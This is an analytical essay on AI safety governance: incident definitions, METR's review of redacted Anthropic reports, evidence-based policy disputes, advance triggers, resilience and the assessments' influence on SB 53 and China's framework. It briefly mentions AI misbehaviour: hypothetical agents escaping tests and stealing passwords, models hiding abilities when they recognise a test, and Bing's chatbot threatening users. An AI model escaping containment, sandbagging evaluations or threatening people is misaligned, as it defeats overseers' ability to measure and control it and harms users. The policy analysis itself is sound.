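NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tasks the centre with helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, guarding against foreign regulation that burdens American technology, and looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

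CAISI's measurements seem more trustworthy than the rhetoric around them. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it described Kimi K2 Thinking, which it had evaluated earlier, as evidence of growing depth in China's AI sector. An agency producing propaganda would probably have omitted those findings. Bias is more likely to enter through the choice of what to test. CAISI has orders to look for hidden Chinese influence and may find some, but it has no equivalent orders for American models.

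### Counting incidents

Comparing incidents is harder because governments haven't agreed on what to count. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could have. The EU's "serious incidents" and California's "critical safety incidents" are narrower.

The table applies these definitions to four invented events.

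| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's bad advice puts a patient in hospital | Incident | Serious incident | Not counted |
| Hiring software illegally rejects older applicants | Incident | Serious incident | Not counted |
| An agent escapes from a test and steals another company's passwords | Incident | Unclear in the Act, but serious under the Commission's guidelines | Probably not counted |
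| A developer stops an agent just before it escapes | Hazard | Not counted | Not counted |

Even when fully disclosed, the same four events count as three incidents and a hazard under the OECD's definitions, two or three serious incidents in Europe, and probably none in California. In California, even the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

The bodies also collect cases differently. The OECD's monitor finds incidents automatically in news reports, so it misses events that no journalist covers. The EU and California rely on companies to report. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Reports to California are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the first anonymous annual summary isn't due until 2027, so a foreign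 regulator may learn how many incidents there were but not whether it has already counted them.

Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs and updated in May 2026, developers voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks. This makes it easier to compare what companies say they do. It can't replace an incident register, because a company can describe how it handles incidents without disclosing any.

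Governments could share records and still keep their own definitions. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting form with 29 criteria, intended to let each country apply its own law to the same facts. If every record stated whether anyone was hurt, whether the system was being tested and whether it escaped containment, officials in Brussels and Sacramento could each count the same cases under their own definitions. They would also need a common reference number for each event, because otherwise one break-in reported to three regulators would look like three separate events.

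### Evidence that only the developer holds

Better forms and test protocols don't help when the evidence stays inside a company. In autumn 2026 the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. With access to internal data, it concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

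That is much better than saying nothing, since readers know roughly what is missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. A second team might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions prevent other teams from examining it.

Anthropic's August report shows how much can be lost between the private and public versions. The public text said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private text gave a best estimate of just under two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Both versions are accurate, but a reader of the public one would probably imagine a speedup well short of double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic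 risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Counting redactions can also understate how much evidence is hidden from outsiders. Anthropic's February 2026 report had no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, yet it relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

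Governments keep secrets too, including the unpublished US testing framework and its classified hacking benchmark.

### Reasons for secrecy and tiered disclosure

Some of this secrecy is justified. ISED's guidance lists three kinds of material that evaluators should not publish: test questions about weapons or cyberattacks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards, and questions that developers could use for training. Publishing the third kind does no direct harm, but it makes the test useless.

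Anthropic's reason is harder to assess. If faster AI research is dangerous, helping competitors speed up is a real risk. But the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much was deleted for each reason.

Tiered disclosure is the usual proposal to address this. Canada's institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes, and the developer. For a hacking test, the public might get the score, the confidence interval and the test conditions. Other institutes would also get the tasks and full logs, so they could repeat the comparison that explained Singapore's maths score. The developer would get the details of any weakness it needs to fix.

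Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the British and American AI safety institutes share some categories of information with the international network of such institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. If an institute has to send its private questions to a company's servers, the company may be able to see them and prepare its next model for them.

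Something like a tiered system already exists. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk and assessed the redactions in the public version. A reviewer with this access can tell others whether the redactions give readers a different view of the risk, and an international panel that can't see the evidence itself can cite that assessment.

This arrangement is weak because the developer chooses who belongs to the trusted tier and what its members may repeat. Governments could reduce that power by agreeing in advance on a few items that no company may redact, such as the estimate, its range and whether a safety threshold has been crossed. They would find it harder to agree on who belongs in the trusted tier. Britain might trust an American institute's account of a classified result, but China probably wouldn't, and the United States is unlikely to show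 Chinese officials the logs.

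## Does asking for shared evidence delay action?

Asking for shared evidence delays action if governments refuse to regulate until they agree on the risk. They don't have to wait, because some rules produce the missing evidence and other measures are worth having whatever the evidence shows. Delay is still a serious worry, because some of what the 2026 assessments said about AI's abilities was out of date by December.

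### The evidence dilemma

Both international assessments start from the evidence dilemma, but they describe it differently. Bengio's February report says that a government that acts too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel's July assessment warns that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act on it, but doesn't mention the risk of a premature rule.

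Sharing evidence can delay action. If five governments agree to act only when all five accept a finding, they must wait for the most reluctant one. Neither assessment calls for such an agreement, and every government remains free to act alone. But a government that wants an excuse for not acting can say it is waiting for the scientists.

### When waiting costs more than acting

Suppose a rule would cost 5 for a year, after which everyone will know whether the risk it addresses is real. There is a 20% chance that it is. If the risk is real, it causes harm of 100 during that year with probability q, and the rule would prevent this harm. Only the first year matters to the choice, because the government will know afterwards whether it needs the rule.

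The expected harm from waiting is 0.2 × q × 100, or 20q. Acting now is better when 20q exceeds 5, which means q is above 25%. The expected harm from waiting is 2 if q is 10% and 10 if q is 50%, compared with 5 for the rule.

Even when q is 50%, there is a 90% chance that the rule will prevent no harm that year, because either the risk isn't real or the harm wouldn't have happened yet. A government that makes the right decision will therefore usually look as if it overreacted.

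The example leaves out a good deal, including that some rules are hard to repeal. If an unnecessary rule stays in force for one extra year, the expected cost of acting rises to 5 + 0.8 × 5, or 9, and q has to exceed 45%. If it stays in force for four extra years, the expected cost is 21, and acting early is never worthwhile, because the expected harm is at most 20. People who want early rules therefore have good reason to include an expiry date.

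The truth may also take much longer than a year to emerge. Or the rule may stop only half the harm because other countries don't have it, which would double the threshold for q to 50%. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance that the risk is real. If that chance were 40%, q would have to exceed only 12.5%, and if it were 5%, acting early would never be worthwhile. Much of the dispute over evidence is about what to do when nobody can defend any of these numbers.

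### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing large models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should adopt "highly committal policy" only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard. They thought a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. Newsom vetoed the bill and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science.

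The seventeen also wanted researchers to study marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for old problems, but the standard is hard to meet for models that don't exist yet, because any estimate of their marginal risk is partly speculation.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks and helps industries avoid regulation. Its main precedent is tobacco. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's advisers had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The paper prints his words beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 and asks readers to guess which is which.

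The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for proof, but not that any particular AI risk is real or that those who ask for evidence are acting in bad faith. Researchers in 1965 could also study thousands of smokers who had died, whereas the most severe AI risks have no past cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, conclude that estimating the probability of such risks is "not meaningful". Casper and colleagues answer that a clean record is weak reassurance. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

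The best argument from critics of waiting for evidence is that the available evidence is skewed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because the documents may turn up in court. A government that waits for evidence therefore depends partly on companies that have good reason not to supply it.

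Casper and colleagues also object that the statement did not disclose the industry ties of five of the seventeen. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The statement should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make its argument wrong.

### Rules that produce evidence

The two sides partly agree on when to wait for evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar position on highly committal policy.

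| Subject | The 2024 statement | The 2025 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Register of powerful models | Might improve transparency | Governments can require it, even for models that are never released |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Needed before release | Governments can require internal and independent assessments |
| Incident reports | Needed, but someone must decide who receives them | Governments can require them promptly |
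| Computing thresholds | No solid evidence supports the current numbers | Good enough for process rules |
| Limits on what developers may do | Need strong evidence | Thin evidence may justify waiting |

The main difference is that Casper and colleagues want governments to require these measures now, whereas Bommasani and colleagues want more research on which companies should disclose what. If governments had to finish that research first, evidence would arrive more slowly. Casper and colleagues are more convincing here, because even if a register's threshold is badly chosen and some companies face unnecessary paperwork, the government still learns who is training powerful models.

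They understate that burden, though, by calling it "practically negligible". Dozens of countries might each want their own forms, and a compulsory outside test can delay a release just as a substantive rule would.

In February 2025, by their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of fifteen evidence-seeking measures. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, an AI safety institute. California has since moved toward such measures. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count prediction, modelling and simulation as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. Their group includes five of the original seventeen. Three months later, California, which had rejected SB 1047, enacted its disclosure law, SB 53.

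The worked example shows when such a rule is worth having. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1, prevents no harm by itself, and reveals whether the risk is real after six months instead of a year. If it is, the government adopts the full rule for the remaining six months at a cost of 2.5. Assume that the harm is equally likely in either half of the year, and that a government adopting the full rule at the start has to keep it all year. The expected cost of reporting first is then 1.5 + 10q, made up of 1 for the reporting rule, 0.5 for the 20% chance of needing the full rule, and 10q for half the expected harm.

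| q | Act now | Wait | Report first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | Wait |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | Report first |
| 30% | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | Report first |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | Act now |

Reporting first is the best choice when q is between 15% and 35%. That range would be narrower if the reports were late or unreliable, so a reporting rule that companies can satisfy with vague documents may not justify even the small burden it imposes.

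### How fast the 2026 assessments aged

In February, Bengio's report said most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematics problems that require novel insight. In December, Anthropic published a paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the case.

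The February report also projected that agents would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, if the length of the tasks they could handle kept doubling every seven months. The day-long tasks of December 2026 look far ahead of that projection partly because of the measure it used. It started from tasks that agents completed 80% of the time, which took people about half an hour. Tasks that agents completed half the time took people about 2.5 hours. Doubling every seven months turns 2.5 hours into about eight hours, or one working day, after a year, so a minister who had applied the trend to the 2.5-hour figure would not have been badly misled.

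The United Nations panel said in July that progress had not slowed and was "potentially accelerating", and that statement has held up well. The panel cited data in which the doubling time had fallen from 6.6 to 4.6 months, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic also found faster progress.

Of these three statements, the one about the trend held up best and the one about what AI could not do held up worst. If task length doubles every seven months, a year-old figure for it will be about three times too low, and if it doubles every 4.6 months, the figure will be about six times too low. Readers could correct for this if assessments printed the doubling time beside each task-length figure.

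Some of AI's limits are disappearing faster than others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The February report's claim that AI could not carry out multi-day projects independently may therefore be out of date for much software work but still hold for some research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

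### Faster updates and forecasts

Short supplements, such as the Key Updates to Bengio's report and the UN panel's planned thematic briefs, reduce the delay between research and publication, but they can't speed up the research itself. If nobody has measured how much AI helps a novice make a weapon, publishing reports every month won't provide that evidence.

Forecasts can fill some of the gap, but they can also underestimate how quickly AI will improve. Experts surveyed for Bengio's report gave AI an even chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. According to the United Nations panel, the best score by spring 2026 was 88%, on a set that seems to include harder problems as well.

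Forecasters also disagree. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that the next few years would compress six years of AI progress into two, while generalists with strong forecasting records gave 8%. If the risk in the worked example had those chances of being real, q would have to exceed 25% using the experts' estimate and 62.5% using the generalists'. A government could therefore reasonably act if it accepted the experts' estimate but wait if it accepted the generalists'.

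Governments can also estimate what a disaster would cost before one happens. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would help estimate the size of the harm (the 100 in the example) more than its probability. Any price for an unprecedented disaster is partly guesswork, but others could challenge the assumptions if the estimators published them.

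### Triggers agreed in advance

A government can decide now what it will do if particular evidence appears. Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a specific model ability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a condition is may still agree on the response. For example, someone who is sure no model will ever be able to take over a hospital's network gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if a model gains that ability.

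A workable trigger needs a test, someone to run it, a response and a deadline. For example, if two government institutes independently find that a model succeeds in more than half of its simulated attacks on a hospital, the model's developer might have to restrict access within 30 days. Governments could share the test and the threshold but choose different responses.

Because rules take time to come into force, the threshold for triggering them has to be well below the level of ability that would be dangerous. If a government needs 14 months to act and the ability doubles every seven months, it should set the threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every 4.6 months, the threshold should be about an eighth of that level. A legislature can shorten the lead time by passing the law in advance and leaving only the start date open.

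Governments can also disagree about whether a trigger's condition has been met. Some leading developers already restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but the United Nations panel notes that the companies define these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. A model that recognises a test may hide the ability that would set off the trigger, and some harms may occur without measurable warning.

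Casper and colleagues call the blueprint and three related milestones "unworkably vague" and fear that others could use similar arguments to stall regulation. That would be a danger if governments had to complete the blueprint before acting on any part. They could avoid this delay by adopting a few precise triggers now and adding others later.

### Resilience

Some measures are worth taking under almost any view of AI risk. The main example is building resilience, the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. This includes strengthening computer systems in hospitals and power grids, developing tools that detect AI-generated content, and preparing officials for unfamiliar emergencies.

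Kapoor and colleagues call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think governments can rely only on making models behave well or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They also expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than AI improves, which is a reason to start building resilience early.

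Resilience requires less agreement because much of its benefit doesn't depend on AI. A hospital that can restore its records within hours is better off whether the attacker was an AI agent or a person. Suppose that upgrading hospital systems costs 5 and stops only half the AI harm in the worked example, but also saves 4 by preventing ordinary attacks. The upgrade is worthwhile when 4 + 10q exceeds 5, which means q must exceed 10%, compared with 25% for the full rule.

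It is less clear that resilience is still neglected. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. But the committed money may not have been spent yet, and "AI resilience" is a fashionable term that can mean almost anything. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. Kapoor and colleagues have an interest in calling resilience neglected, because they are founding a research organisation that will work on it. They still seem right that preparation is lacking, though not that resilience gets too little attention.

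Resilience also shifts costs from the companies that create a risk to the hospitals and power companies that face it. The UN panel considers poorer countries especially vulnerable to misuse because their local resilience is limited, but these countries may not be able to pay to improve it. Resilience also offers little protection against harm that nobody could recover from, such as the worst loss-of-control scenarios. In those cases, governments would still have to decide whether to restrict developers with little evidence to go on.

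## Have the assessments changed what governments do?

The two international assessments have shaped the wording of some policies, but the public record doesn't show a government reversing a decision because of them. The clearest example of influence is in California, where the International AI Safety Report informed a state expert report, which then informed SB 53. Similar documents in China are weaker evidence of influence than they appear to be.

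### Four levels of influence

An assessment can influence a government to different degrees. Take the International AI Safety Report's finding that tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in use. From weakest to strongest, its influence could be:

1. A citation. A minister quotes the finding in a speech.
2. Borrowed categories. An agency sorts AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, as the report does.
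3. A rule that follows a finding. Lawmakers require developers to keep monitoring models after release and give the finding as their reason.
4. A changed decision. A government that had planned to rely on tests before release drops the plan after reading the finding.

The text of a policy is usually enough to show that it cites an assessment or borrows one of its categories. Showing that a rule is based on a finding requires evidence that lawmakers knew of the finding and used it. To show that an assessment changed a decision, one also needs evidence of what the government would otherwise have done, such as an earlier draft. Some influence leaves no trace, for instance when officials read an assessment and abandon a bad rule before writing it down.

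### From the international report to SB 53

California is a good place to look because successive versions of its bill are public. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes the state as one of the two jurisdictions most able to pass binding rules for frontier developers, along with the US federal government.

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie to lead a report on governing AI. In the final version of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues write that they "build directly upon" the International AI Safety Report for their account of AI's abilities and risks. They repeat its three risk categories and quote its description of the evidence dilemma. They cite gaps in the evidence as their reason for exploring public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting.

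Some of the state report's wording went into the law. The table compares the two, using the enacted text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Subject | State report, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of policy | "should balance the technology's benefits and material risks" | "should balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks" |
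| Incident reports | "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of AI" | "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence" |
| Main dangers | "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" | "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" |

The phrase in the third row originated in the international report. It comes from the state report's summary of risks for which the international experts had found unclear but growing evidence. That summary also listed large effects on jobs, which legislators left out. They attributed the remaining dangers to "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the international report's three risk categories. The law credits the state report but doesn't name the international one.

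Legislative staff also drew directly on the International AI Safety Report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cites it at least eight times in its analysis for a September 2025 hearing, including for the three risk categories and the evidence dilemma. This is strong evidence that SB 53 borrowed its categories from the report.

It is harder to show that the law's duties follow from the findings. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves the bill as it stood before the state experts published their draft. The bill then contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, but its definition of a critical risk already covered weapons, cyberattacks, crimes committed by a model with little human involvement, and models that evade control. Legislators therefore didn't need the state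 report for a list of dangers. They might have taken the list from the international report, published in January, but the committee's 2024 analysis of SB 1047 had already discussed loss of control. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations also came from SB 1047.

The disclosure duties appeared in July 2025, a month after the final state report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. But the duties had a precedent in SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols and the publication of redacted records. The new bill left out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which fits the state report's emphasis on transparency. The governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed the new bill.

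Of these cases, this one comes closest to a changed decision, but the state report was mostly responsible. The international report provided an agreed summary of the risks, which saved the state report's writers work and lent them authority. They would probably have recommended much the same without that summary, since five of them had already called for similar measures in September 2024.

Expert advice also had less influence where industry objected. The state report recommends evaluations by third parties, but legislators dropped a provision that would have required independent audits from 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's analysis first describes the bill as intended to implement the state report's recommendations, and later says it incorporates "some" of them.

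### China's safety framework

The report's categories are most likely to have entered Chinese policy, if they have at all, through the AI Safety Governance Framework of TC260, the standards committee. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later, and neither is binding.

The second version sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and "derivative" risks to society and the environment. The derivative class, which includes job losses and pressure on energy supplies, resembles the international report's systemic risks. The other two don't match the report's categories, which separate deliberate harm from accidents. The Chinese framework groups deepfake scams with flaws in chips and software, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI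 Risks*. The framework also treats the extreme case of AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, while the international report classifies it as a malfunction.

Sources disagree about which classes the first version contained. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the derivative class as new in 2025. If so, TC260 added a class for effects on society eight months after the first full international edition, which would be consistent with borrowing but wouldn't prove it. Geopolitechs, however, writes that all three classes existed in 2024, in which case there is no change to explain.

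China's interest in extreme risks also predates that edition. China's September 2024 framework already discussed biological and cyber misuse and loss of control, as AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* notes. The interim version of the international report had appeared four months earlier, so it may have had some influence on the framework.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for the 2025 changes, connecting them to a year of advances in AI, particularly the spread of open models and the arrival of reasoning models. An expert quoted by China Daily said the new version aligned China with international norms, but his examples were "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good", slogans much older and broader than anything in the International AI Safety Report.

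The case that the assessments have changed binding rules is even weaker. Sheehan and Singer write that China has regulated AI mainly to control politically sensitive content. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, and that a standard for AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly. The framework could still matter later, since Sheehan and Singer expect officials to turn parts of it into standards, as they did with the labelling of AI-generated content.

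The claim that Chinese rules use the report's categories therefore doesn't hold for version 2.0 of the framework. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a version 3.0, which may use different classes. The paper also describes the international report's three categories as one of several complementary schemes, alongside MIT's risk database and AI companies' frameworks.

Chinese experts may be a more important channel than documents for bringing ideas about AI risk into China, and they can pass those ideas on without anyone citing a report. The Carnegie Endowment calls the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, "a significant victory" for a group of Chinese policy advocates who had long warned of catastrophic risks. China has also had a nominee on the international report's advisory panel since the first full edition.

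### The European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers many of the same dangers as the International AI Safety Report. But Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code, so the overlap may reflect his views and those of his colleagues more than anything officials learned from the report. The assessments can't have had much influence on the AI Act itself, because lawmakers settled its text before the first full edition was published.

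At the Geneva dialogue, the EU called for an independent scientific baseline and supported the UN panel's work as a foundation for future talks, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). This endorses the panel without committing the EU to act on its findings. The endorsement was also easy for the EU, since it already had the kind of rules that a worrying report would tend to justify.

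### Citations in other countries

Two examples are citations, the weakest level of influence. Australia's industry department summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on a web page and names the Australian on the report's advisory panel. The department concludes that developers and policymakers need to adopt "appropriate risk management practices", but does not announce a rule. On the OECD's AI policy site, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the same edition to argue that better tests would reduce policymakers' uncertainty.

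Officials and advisers also discuss the findings in private. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting about the second edition at the British High Commission in Ottawa. Participants wanted countries such as Canada to lead on safety because they doubted American good faith. Such meetings could lead to policy, but this one mostly shows that people who already work on AI governance read the report.

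Britain commissioned the report and still has no law on frontier models. South Korea has a comprehensive AI law, but its parliament passed it in December 2024, a month before the report's first full edition came out.

### Decisions without visible effect

Neither assessment appears to have influenced the main US federal decisions of 2026. The evidence behind the June executive order and export controls came from companies and concerned particular models. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that, according to Tanner and colleagues, tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The dispute over those limits is about who controls the technology, which no survey of research could settle. American officials had commented on drafts of the second edition, so they knew what the international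 experts thought.

The EU's delay of its rules for high-risk uses is a poor test of whether the assessments influence governments. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because standards were missing, and both assessments contained little on whether the standards were ready. The second edition of the international assessment had also dropped its section on bias, the main danger in hiring software, which is one of the high-risk uses. The UN panel's report came out less than four weeks before the delay took effect.

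Summit texts are a fairer test, because governments had the findings when they wrote them. The first full edition was ready for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit's statement emphasized access and economic benefit. That summer the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity, which Lawfare describes as a pivot to "an almost exclusive focus" on AI's benefits. Lawfare attributes the change to the Trump administration, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's successes. *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, concludes that every major power chose innovation over accountability that year. This is too sweeping, since the EU's duties for frontier developers began in August 2025, but it describes the summits well.

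Bengio told Transformer that he didn't expect treaties at the New Delhi summit and that coordination between countries could be informal. At the summit, he and another speaker said a layer of "policy options" was missing between scientific evidence and legislation, according to Digital Watch. They suggested that scientists could set out possible courses of action without choosing one. The California case supports their suggestion, because California's experts did roughly this when they turned an international summary of risks into principles that a legislator could put in a bill.

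### Other explanations for similar policies

Governments may cite an assessment because it supports what they already wanted to do. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a government changed its policy in response to an unwelcome finding, but none of these cases shows that.

The same people also contributed to several of the documents. Bengio commented on the draft of the California report, as did Arvind Narayanan, who is far more sceptical of extreme risks. Scott Singer was a lead writer of that report and co-wrote the analysis of China's framework. The influence could still be real, but governments may be listening to a small group of experts who would have given the same advice without an international assessment.

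Rules can also resemble one another because officials copy them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most frontier AI frameworks, including SB 53 and the EU's code, share basic elements such as risk assessment, risk mitigation and a published safety plan. Its comparison includes the commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024, the month the interim report appeared. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

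Governments may instead be adopting similar policies because they are watching the same models improve. GCSP describes such policies as "emerging independently" in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi. That doesn't rule out the view, reported by Tanner and colleagues, that the assessments contributed. A report can help officials describe a danger they had already noticed.

### How much the record can show

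The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report is less than two years old, and the UN panel's report is five months old. SB 53 took under nine months from introduction to signature, but the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act. Laws influenced by the 2026 assessments may not exist yet. The lack of changed decisions so far is therefore weak evidence that the assessments don't work, and almost no evidence about the UN panel.

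Tanner and colleagues note that the Global Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, so the panel may also have few chances to influence governments as a group.

California will soon provide a better test of whether the assessments change policy. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year in light of new evidence, scientific literature and international standards. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the department proposed replacing the computing threshold because of something the international experts had found, and legislators agreed, an assessment would have led to a change in the law.
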